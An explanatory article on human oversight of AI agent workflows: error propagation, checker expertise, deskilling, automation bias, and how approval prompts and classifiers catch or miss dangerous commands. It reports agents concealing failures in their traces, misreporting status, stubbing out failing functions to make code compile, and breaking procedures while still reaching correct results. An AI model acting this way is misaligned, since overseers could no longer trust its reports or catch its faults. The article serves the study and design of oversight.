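# Auditing the automated steps of AI-assisted work when supervision moves from skilled individuals to organisations

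## What is step-by-step supervision of AI work?

In step-by-step supervision, a person checks each step of an AI system's work, and can correct it, before the next step begins. For example, a lawyer might ask a language model to search for case law, then read the list of cases and remove two that a higher court has since overruled before the model summarises the rest. A programmer who reads every edit to a file before accepting it is also supervising step by step. The method is slow and depends heavily on the person's knowledge of the subject.

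Step-by-step supervision becomes harder when an organisation gives the same kind of work to hundreds of people through a *seamless interface*, which delivers a result but hides the steps and hand-offs behind it. There are many more steps to check, the typical person in charge of them is less able to spot a bad one, and the screen no longer shows them. Researchers and companies have proposed many partial remedies, but nobody has solved the problem.

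### Terms

Here, a *workflow* is a task done in a series of steps, some or all of which an AI system takes. A *step* is one intermediate action or decision, such as a search, a calculation, a file edit or a choice of source. An *agent* is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a spreadsheet, to take a series of actions towards a goal.

People in the field define "workflow" and "agent" differently. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reserves "workflow" for systems whose path programmers have fixed in code, and "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complained that most people who say "agent" assume everybody else shares their definition. The broader sense of "workflow", which covers both, is more useful for checking, because a wrong figure does the same damage whether a programmer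 or a model chose the order of the steps.

The *trace* is the account of an agent's steps shown to a person. The *log* is the record of events that the software running the agent keeps. A trace might read "harmonised units across studies", while the log holds the numbers before and after the conversion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. A checker who has only the trace therefore relies on the agent's own account of what it did.

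An *audit* is an examination of completed steps by someone or something that did not carry them out, so an agent that rereads its own work is not auditing it.

### A briefing in eight steps

Suppose an analyst needs a two-page briefing on a medicine's side effects. An agent (1) sets the question, (2) searches the literature, (3) selects studies, (4) extracts the figures, (5) converts them to common units, (6) calculates, (7) drafts the text and (8) adds the citations. This invented example resembles one in *The spectrum* (2022), by the research organisation Ought, where the question is whether iron supplements will help or hurt a particular person. The procedure begins with clarifying the question, goes on to screening each study for its population, design and risk of bias, and ends with a summary of the studies that remain. Ought chose literature review because only a good process can be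 expected to give a correct answer.

Suppose that a trial of the medicine reports serious bleeding at 2.4 cases per 100 patient-years (a patient-year is one patient followed for one year). A study of an older medicine reports 8 cases per 1,000 patient-years. The briefing gives all rates per 1,000, so the right figure for the new medicine is 24, three times the rate of the older one. At step five, the agent copies 2.4 without multiplying it by ten. The later steps add no new errors. Step six divides 2.4 by 8, step seven turns the answer into "serious bleeding was about 70% less common than with the older medicine", and step eight cites a real trial.

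The reader of this briefing sees a clear sentence with a source. If she searches the trial for 2.4, she finds it. A specialist in bleeding disorders might find the rate oddly low, but most readers don't know enough to question it.

Researchers find slips like this when they examine the steps of AI calculations. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (2026) audits a benchmark in which models compute clinical scores from patient notes. The model must find the values, recall the formula and do the arithmetic, including any unit conversions, and an error at any step carries through to the answer. In *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026), 80 errors came from extracting the wrong values and 66 from the calculating tool that the model had generated, including errors in unit conventions, rounding rules and date boundaries. One such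 tool correctly computed 162.935 × 0.75/25 to return a steroid dose of 4.89 mg, but the conversion factor was for the wrong steroid.

It is hard to tell how common unit errors are on their own. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (2025) groups them with bad formatting and odd date styles in a residual category. Before any extra training or prompting, most failures in that paper came from misremembered formulas and rules. The example here is a unit error because it is easy to follow, but a wrong formula at step six would be just as invisible in the finished text.

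### Four activities under one name

An organisation that promises a "human in the loop" may have in mind any of several things, and most of them would not have caught the 2.4. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to aviation, where the human is there to prevent harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises an action, and to machine learning, where the human's responses feed further training. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, note that it covers both an annotator who labels examples for a learning system and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. In work with agents it commonly refers to one of these four:

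| Activity | What the person examines | When | Would it catch the 2.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action | One proposed action, in an approval prompt | Before that action runs | No. Converting units is a reasonable thing to do |
| Reviewing a plan | The list of intended steps | Before any step runs | No. The plan is sound and the error does not exist yet |
| Checking the output | The finished briefing | After the last step | Rarely. The text is consistent with itself |
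| Auditing the steps | The log, the trace and the intermediate figures | After the steps | Yes, if the auditor opens step five and compares the units |

Step-by-step supervision involves more than approving each action beforehand. The supervisor also has to check what the action produced before the next one builds on it. Reviewing the plan is still useful because a badly set question is easiest to catch at that stage. Tools such as *AgentClick* (2026) let a person edit the plan directly instead of asking for changes in a chat window.

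Baum and Laux classify human roles by what happens when the person does nothing. The person is a gate if the work stops and a switch if it continues. A switch can redirect the process, but the process can run without one. A mandatory sign-off on the finished briefing is a gate, even if signing has become routine. An audit is usually a switch. If it happens before the briefing goes out, it can still correct that briefing, but a later audit can only improve the next one. Baum and Laux also describe a more distant role, in which people set limits before the system runs and revise them based on what it does. An example would be a standing rule that all conversions go through one tested script.

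Many deployed systems add a trigger that halts the agent and calls a person. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build these systems, lists the usual signals: sensitive data, an irreversible operation, or confidence below a threshold. The unit conversion involves no sensitive data and anyone could reverse it, so the system would call a person only if the agent's confidence in the figure fell below the threshold.

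### The cost of reading everything

No one has measured the error rate of this workflow, so the per-step rates here are assumptions. Suppose each of the eight steps has a 98% chance of being right when every step before it was right. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) grades medical calculations similarly, counting a step as correct only if the one before it is. The chance that all eight steps are right is then 0.98 to the eighth power, or 0.85, so about 15% of briefings contain an error. That share falls to about 8% if the per-step rate is 99%, and rises to about 34% if it is 95%. Some of these errors will not change the briefing's conclusion.

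The assumption that briefings are independent is less reliable. An agent that misreads one table layout will probably misread it every time, in which case every briefing that draws on the trial has the same fault.

If checking each step takes five minutes, an eight-step briefing takes 40 minutes to check, and 500 briefings a month take about 333 hours, roughly the full working time of two people. Those 500 briefings contain 4,000 steps, of which about 80 are faulty. A checker who caught every fault would read an average of 50 steps to find each one, which would take a little over four hours. In practice, checkers miss some faults, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs.

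The problem can now have an exact form. Let N be the number of briefings, s the number of steps in each and e the share of steps that are faulty. Let c be the share of steps that somebody examines, and d the *detection rate*: of the faulty steps in front of a checker, the share that the checker catches. If checkers choose their steps without regard to where the faults lie, the expected number of faulty steps that get through is

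N × s × e × (1 − c × d).

Suppose a skilled analyst produces 20 briefings a month, reads every step and catches 90% of the faulty ones. She misses 0.32 faulty steps a month, or about one every three months. Her organisation then increases production to 500 briefings a month and sets aside 40 hours a month for checking, which is enough for 60 briefings. If the new checkers catch half the faulty steps in the briefings they read, about 75 a month get through. That is more than 200 times as many as the analyst missed, though the number of briefings has risen only 25-fold.

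The task is to keep c × d high while volume rises, the average checker's skill falls and the interface shows less. These pressures affect different parts of monitoring. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) names three preconditions for monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. An interface that leaves out the trial's original table fails the first condition, however skilled the checker. A hurried checker is more likely to miss information that is shown. An untrained checker may see "per 100" beside "per 1,000" and not realise that the difference matters.

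Adding expert hours is the obvious solution, but it is expensive. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a theoretical paper on inspection, treats a verdict on every step as the gold standard and says this requires an expert to evaluate every step or a formal verifier to check every inference. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine-learning systems, adds that continuous expert review raises mental workload as well as cost, and that reviewers may disagree about what counts as correct. It recommends selective human oversight but does not specify which cases to select. Organisations decide how many hours to spend on checking, and research on human-centred AI has not helped much at that level. According to Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, this research deals mainly with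 the individual workspace and seldom examines the organisation systematically.

### When the output is enough

Checking the result is often enough, and checking the steps is worth this effort only when it is not. If verifying a result takes far less work than producing it, and the verification covers everything the user cares about, nobody needs to read the steps. Formal mathematics comes close to the ideal case, because a program can test a proof by fixed rules however the proof was produced. Even there, some human judgement is needed. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), on translating mathematics into machine-checkable form, keeps human review for matters such as the choice of definitions, and warns that an unsupervised agent may skip work and misreport its status.

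Programmers can also check software by running tests, but tests cover only what somebody thought to test. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a set of altered programs that pass every existing test but no longer do what their documentation describes. One alteration replaces exact matching with a looser comparison of meaning, so an evaluation score measures something different. These programs show that such faults can pass the tests, but not how often agents introduce them, because the team made the changes on purpose.

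In other work, the user needs the right procedure as well as the right result. A customer-service agent, for example, may book the right flight after skipping a required authorisation. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) re-examined airline and retail tasks that a standard benchmark had scored as successes, and found that 27–78% of them concealed a violation of procedure, depending on the model and the domain. An AI model made most of those judgements, and the team's own reading of 131 cases also found faults in the benchmark. Violations also vary in seriousness. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for the same kind of hidden violation, and one of the most frequent was messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which occurred in 128 of 140 traces from Claude and does not harm the customer. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to harm, but they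 show that an agent can break rules and still reach the correct result.

Machine learning has a similar comparison in how models are trained. *Process supervision* gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, while *outcome supervision* gives feedback on the final answer alone. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), reward models (models trained to score solutions) picked better answers to mathematics problems when they had learned from step feedback than when they had learned from outcomes. One weakness of looking only at the answer was that wrong reasoning sometimes reached the right one. The difference may be larger outside mathematics, since *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) expects the two kinds of feedback to agree less closely in other domains. However, mathematical steps are unusually clear-cut, and *FindTheFlaws* (2025) treats it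 as an open question whether process supervision carries over to medicine or law.

The most direct evidence on how well people check an agent's office work comes from a small study. In *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 20 regular users of AI agents judged whether an agent had completed tasks such as screening CVs or sorting customer reviews. They judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions when they had a graph of the agent's steps, and in 7 of 23 when they had only the chat and the results. Those who looked only at the output judged correctly in one of ten sessions. Participants chose their own way of checking, so the careful ones may have chosen the better methods. Every task contained an error, so the experiment could not measure how many false alarms the graph would cause.

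The gain also depended on the kind of error. When the agent had sent two groups of articles to the wrong places, the graph raised success from one session in six to five in six. When the agent had accepted a fictional town as European, the graph raised success only from two sessions in six to three. The unit slip is like the second error, because the "Convert units" step is in the right place in the sequence but contains a wrong number. A checker will find it only by opening the step and comparing the number with the trial's own table.

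## What do skilled practitioners bring to supervision that others lack?

Many workplaces have someone like the hypothetical analyst who checks 20 briefings a month and catches 90% of the faulty steps. She knows the subject well enough to notice a wrong step. She also chose the steps, has learned where the agent tends to fail, has few briefings to read, and will have to answer for a mistake. Of these conditions, researchers have the most data on knowledge of the subject and almost none on who has to answer for a mistake.

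### Five conditions, applied to the briefing

Skilled practitioners bring knowledge of the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude used each transcript to rate the user's expertise at that task on a five-point scale and judge whether the session had succeeded. A "verified" success also needed hard evidence, such as a passing test. Novices had a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices and 15% of experts still reached a verified success.

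Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels. Knowing the problem mattered more than knowing how to program. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but can state exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce.

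For the briefing, this suggests that a working knowledge of the medicine is more useful than skill in using the agent, because it gives the analyst a reason to open step five.

These results are somewhat circular. Claude inferred expertise partly from whether the user tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct the user, so catching a mistake could raise a user's expertise rating. Success was then judged from the same transcript.

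**Choosing the steps.** In the same sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) and 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). Similarly, the analyst decided that every rate should be per 1,000 patient-years, and the agent decided how to calculate them. Because she set the unit, she knows that any trial reporting per 100 needs a conversion, and she can look for it. A colleague who receives the finished briefing doesn't know that a conversion took place.

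Expertise also increases the amount to check. A typical prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice.

The analyst learns where the agent fails by watching it do the same kind of work many times. If it has twice lost a denominator that appeared only in a table's header row, she will open step five first. Some of that knowledge will go out of date when the supplier changes the model.

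**Handling few cases.** Twenty briefings a month at 40 minutes each take a little over 13 hours, which one person can manage. The number of steps in each case matters too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people appeared to be involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. One likely reason, the company says, is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

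**Facing the consequences.** If the briefing misleads a doctor, the analyst who signed it will probably hear about it. That gives her a motive to check and teaches her which errors get through. Someone in a large pool of checkers may never learn that the briefing misled anyone. Neither Anthropic study recorded who would face the consequences of a mistake, so the case for this condition rests on reasoning. However, the person who answers for a briefing usually also wants it finished, which is a motive to check less.

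### What experienced users of Claude Code do differently

By default, Claude Code shows an approval prompt before each action, but users can choose to approve all actions automatically. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions of experience. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.

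These two trends make sense together if people are changing how they supervise. A user who approves every action has little need to interrupt, because the agent already stops for permission and she can refuse the next request. Once she turns the prompts off, she can only change the agent's course by interrupting. In Baum and Laux's terms, the experienced user has changed from a gate to a switch, so the work now continues if she does nothing. The change is far from complete, since more than half of sessions at the 750 mark still involved some manual approval.

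None of this shows that experienced users catch a larger share of errors. Anthropic counted interruptions, but calculating a detection rate also requires the total number of errors. Suppose a newcomer's 100 turns contain 10 errors, and she interrupts five times, catching one error each time. An experienced user takes on harder work, so his 100 turns contain 20 errors, and he catches nine in the same way. He interrupts almost twice as often, but he catches 45% of the errors in his work, compared with her 50%.

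Users often interrupt the agent for reasons unrelated to errors. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive. In 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7%, the user wanted to take the next step personally.

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may be attempting harder tasks, and that the default settings push newcomers towards approving each action. The people who stay for 750 sessions may also have been different from the start. Among the company's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The fall in interventions might reflect better work by the agent, less attention from the staff,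 or both.

The method may also suit programming better than other work because, as Anthropic points out, people can test software, compare versions and review the result before releasing it. An analyst who lets the agent run has to notice the missing conversion as it happens, because nobody has written a test that would catch it later.

### One engineer and a million lines of code

This kind of supervision can cover a very large change when the software has a very thorough set of tests. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of Zig. Jarred Sumner ran about 50 agent workflows over 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once, and the finished change added just over a million lines. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December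 2025, so this is an employee's account of his employer's product.

Sumner met most of the five conditions unusually well. He had written the first version of Bun himself, he designed the workflows, and he describes going to sleep worrying about crashes. He had only one project to supervise, but it was far too big to read. At one line per second, without sleep, a million lines would take nearly 12 days. He had to divide the checking:

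| Checker | What it covered |
|---|---|
| Sumner | The written guides for the translation; the output of running workflows; a large amount of old and new code, side by side; whether the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies; whether the tests were running and not being skipped |
| Compiler and test suite | Whether the code compiled, with about 16,000 errors at one stage; whether Bun still behaved correctly, with over a million individual checks on each of the three platforms for which he gives figures |
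| AI checkers (models that judge another model's work) | Every change, with at least two reviewers for each, working separately from the agent that wrote it |

The compiler and the tests are mechanical checks, which apply fixed rules and give the same result each time. Sumner worked largely on what they did not cover. Before the agents translated all 1,448 files, he tried the process on three. He also spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should map onto Rust.

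Sumner then watched the agents for bad habits and changed their instructions when he found any. When he told them to make the code compile, they began replacing the functions that failed with empty stand-ins. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and he reports that the problem stopped within hours. In general, he fixed the process that produced the code rather than individual lines.

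Some errors still got through. Sumner lists 19 known regressions (things that worked before and then broke), all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a necessary function was called inside an assertion (a check on the program's own state). Zig runs that function in every build, but Rust drops the whole line from the release build that users receive, so the function never ran and some web projects stopped refreshing properly. The missing unit conversion is a very similar fault, since the agent copies the text "2.4" unchanged but its meaning changes.

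Another regression was easier to see. The agents had set a size limit of 64 where the original used 2,048, and a comment beside the new limit described it as a placeholder. Anyone who read that line closely had a reason to question it, but it passed every layer of checking.

The 19 regressions are only those that people found, and nobody knows how many remain. The new version is in use, however. Willison (2026) found a version of Bun newer than the latest official release in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports Sumner's claim that the product already runs on the Rust port. The port shows that one expert can supervise a very large job when a strong test suite already exists. We can't tell how much of the result was due to his expertise, because no engineer with less experience attempted the same job with the same tests.

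### Does the skill last?

If supervision depends on knowing the subject, it matters whether people keep that knowledge once an AI system does much of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

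The study compared two three-month periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation, other trends over time and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations for the fall. The patients in the later period were slightly younger and more of them were men. Adenomas are more common in older people and in men, so these differences would have opposite effects. The fall remained after the team adjusted for age and sex, but the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

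A Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the tool, while they used it and after it was gone. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
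|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (more than 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did not clearly improve or get worse between the start and the end. However, that comparison did not adjust for differences between patients. In the final phase, these doctors saw older patients and fewer with inflammatory bowel disease, which may have affected the result.

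Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations during the same weeks, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the tool is gone, but their trial can't rule out a lasting one. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a drop from 28.3% to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Also, three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

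An organisation that uses an AI tool all year puts its experts in the same position as the Polish doctors. If the effect is real, they will be at their weakest while the tool is in use, when they are supposed to catch what it misses. Neither study tested this directly, because finding a growth unaided is a different task from noticing that the AI has missed one.

Another risk is that people never acquire the skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments repeatedly find that AI help can raise performance on the task at hand while later unaided ability stays flat or falls, though the outcome depends heavily on how people use the tool. The paper warns that companies can easily see people using skills they already have, but have much more trouble seeing whether new staff are gaining any. It does not claim that AI is eroding learning on a large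 scale.

Practice records from competitive programmers suggest that the effect of AI use on skill differs between people. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a practice and contest site that does not enforce limits on AI help. A practice style that the paper connects with AI use was associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those linked to elite competition teams. The elite users may have practised with AI in a more useful way, or perhaps they would have improved anyway.

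Training with AI can also go well. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. The study used existing records and covered only six doctors.

An analyst who has converted hundreds of rates by hand knows what a plausible bleeding rate looks like. A successor who has read only finished briefings may never learn to recognise a wrong figure, and the organisation may not notice that he lacks this skill until she leaves.

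### How much better are experts at checking?

A sceptic could reasonably say that all this takes the value of expert checking for granted. Sumner's account has no comparison group, and Anthropic's measure of expertise is partly based on the corrections it is supposed to explain. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found more polyps in every phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that these doctors may have examined the bowel more carefully or overestimated the size of what they found.

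It is also unclear who gains most from AI help. In *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial with 795 patients, the tool significantly raised detection among experts but not among less experienced doctors, the reverse of the Norwegian pattern.

A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could insert known faults (seeded errors) into a set of briefings, give the same set to specialists and newcomers, then count the faults each group caught and the sound steps each group wrongly rejected. None of the studies above did this, so the analyst's 90% detection rate remains an assumption.

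The organisation's problem does not depend much on that number. If she catches only 60% of faulty steps, she misses about 1.3 a month instead of 0.3, but the organisation producing 500 briefings still lets about 75 through, nearly 60 times as many.

Hiring better checkers would barely reduce the number of faults that get through. If everyone who shares the 40 monthly checking hours caught 90% of the faults in the briefings they read, as the analyst was supposed to, the number would fall from 75 to 71, because they would still read only 60 of the 500 briefings. An expert can do more by following Sumner's example and turning what she knows into a rule for every briefing. She might require the agent to copy each figure together with its denominator, and have a script reject any figure without one. The rule would also cover the 440 briefings that nobody reads, but someone has to know that denominators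 go missing before they can write it.

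## Why do people approve steps without reading them?

An approval prompt is useless unless somebody reads it, unlike a rule that automatically rejects any figure without its denominator. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code prompts for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network.

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Five months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the share at 93% and attributed this to "approval fatigue". Most of the commands are routine, so a careful reader would approve most of them too. Many users also avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, about half of the active users of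 the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those users had made the rule broad enough to allow practically any command.

Fatigue is one reason people approve steps too easily. Researchers who study how people work with machines have found several others, and more than one can apply to the same approval.

### Trusting the machine's answer

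Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, has been easiest to measure in medicine. The clearest experimental estimate, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, comes from Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms (X-rays of the breast). Each image came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

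| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI system's suggestion was right, the radiologists' experience made almost no difference. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists did best, but even they rated fewer than half of the images correctly. An organisation that tested its checkers only on cases the AI system had got right would therefore not learn which of them could catch a mistake.

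The suggestions did not come from a real product, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they think is from an AI system. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the later cases, which gave the radiologists far more chances to become suspicious than a real tool with a 2% error rate would.

A related problem is complacency, in which people monitor an automated system less closely than they should. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, found that it occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. A programmer who does other work while the agent runs is in this position when a prompt appears.

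### Looking for something that rarely happens

Attention also fades with time. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She drew on vigilance studies by Mackworth (1950).

An approval prompt is harder to overlook than a dial because the agent waits for a reply, but a reply doesn't prove that anyone has read the prompt. Bainbridge notes that making operators write down readings was a traditional way to keep them alert, but that people can copy numbers without taking them in.

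People also miss rare faults even when they aren't tired. A checker who starts fresh in the morning may overlook a fault if the last 200 steps she saw were fine, because she has learned to expect another good one. Bainbridge also noticed that operators stop monitoring equipment effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. People may therefore check an agent less effectively as it becomes more reliable. Bainbridge rejected making the computer fail more often on purpose, because operators would then stop trusting it.

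Approving commands without reading them can be a reasonable choice for the user. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, that reading a command properly takes 20 seconds, and that a user who reads it has an even chance of spotting the danger. She then spends 20 × 1,000 / 0.5 = 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours, for each dangerous command she stops. If she would lose less than 11 hours of work to a dangerous command, she saves time by not reading. Her employer might lose far more, for example if the command deletes a customer database, but she may not take that into account when she is busy.

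### The job that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge's main argument is that automation leaves people with the tasks they are least prepared for. Engineers automate what they can and leave the operator the rest, which Bainbridge calls "an arbitrary collection of tasks". These usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from the machine requires more skill than normal operation, because something has already gone wrong. Yet the operator has had less practice, since the machine now does the routine work. Bainbridge warned that the first automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

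The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. Manual operators would arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who approves an agent's 51st command has often not followed the previous 50, and she has a few seconds to decide. She may know what a deletion command does but not whether the folder it names is a temporary copy or the only one.

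If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, she also can't easily tell when one of those decisions is wrong. She can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and Bainbridge calls this an "impossible task". Checking everything properly adds work. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath (1980) in which performance was worse with the computer's help, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and the checking increased their workload.

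Some of this applies less to office work. Unlike a chemical reactor, an agent can be paused while the reviewer thinks, and the reviewer can look up what it did earlier. But organisations use agents to save the time this would take.

It is not clear how these effects combine. Jacomuzzi, Alioto and Magni (2026), in *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems*, examined ten reviews of cognitive bias in work with AI and found the literature fragmented, with many reviews covering only one bias or one field.

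### A dangerous command in every session

Anthropic has measured how often people stop a dangerous command when all of these pressures act at once. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers and told them it was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran.

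The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automatic classifier, an AI model that reviews actions in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also found that the testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

This fall could come from inattention or from an expectation that every prompt is harmless, because both grow with each prompt. It could also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, and those who had already handled 50 prompts when it appeared may have clicked fastest from the start.

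Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands. This matters because a tester who refused everything would have caught every dangerous command without reading any of them. The nearest comparison is ordinary use, where people reject 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at a similar rate, by the end of a long session they were barely more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a harmless one.

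In the earlier formula, a person who approves every prompt appears to examine every step, so c is 1. With d at 0.136, c × d is 0.136. An expert who reads only 12% of the steps but catches 90% of the faults in them scores 0.108, which is nearly as good. The comparison is rough, since spotting a dangerous command is different from spotting a faulty calculation. Still, an organisation's records would show complete human approval for the first person and 12% coverage for the expert.

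The 13.6% figure may not hold for human checking in general. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result to explain why it was making that product the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would not have harmed them, and people guarding their own files might be more careful. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and a subtly wrong step, like the unit conversion in the medical briefing, would be harder to notice.

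The testers' background is also uncertain. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but the caption on its chart calls them "paid developers" (reproduced in Willison, 2026, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*).

### What a person adds to the classifier

An organisation might hope to get the best of both by having a person approve whatever the classifier lets through. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and that testers refused six that the classifier had allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

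| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 137 (15%) of the 937 commands that the classifier caught, but six (5%) of the 116 that it missed. The testers therefore helped least where the classifier had failed. Together, the two checks would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, which raises the detection rate from 89.0% with the classifier alone to 89.6%.

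If the two had made their mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. They caught fewer, which suggests that some commands were hard for both to catch, perhaps because they looked more like ordinary work. But even 16 catches would have raised the total only to 90.5%, so the main problem is that the testers caught few commands of any kind.

In general, when a second checker looks at what the first one has let through, the combined detection rate is

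d₁ + (1 − d₁) × m,

where d₁ is the first checker's detection rate and m is the share of the first checker's misses that the second one catches. Here that gives 0.890 + 0.110 × 0.052, or 0.896. A reviewer who caught half of the classifier's misses would raise the total to 94.5%. An organisation that wants to know whether a human reviewer is worth having therefore needs to measure m. The reviewer's overall detection rate could be misleading, because it may come mostly from faults that the classifier would have stopped anyway.

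If each session had contained 50 prompts, the testers would have answered more than 52,000 prompts for the six extra catches, or almost 9,000 for each one. Real sessions rarely contain a dangerous command, so people would have to answer many more prompts for each extra catch.

However, nobody in the study reviewed commands that the classifier had already screened. People might read a command even less carefully if they knew the classifier had approved it, or more carefully if it handled the routine commands and they saw only a few doubtful ones. Willison accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

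### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single action. They can presumably read both, so the difference may reflect what gets their attention.

One likely reason is that a plan concerns what to build, which Anthropic found users mostly decide for themselves, while a shell command concerns how to build it, which they mostly leave to the agent. A user can check whether the agent has understood what she wants by comparing the plan with her own intentions.

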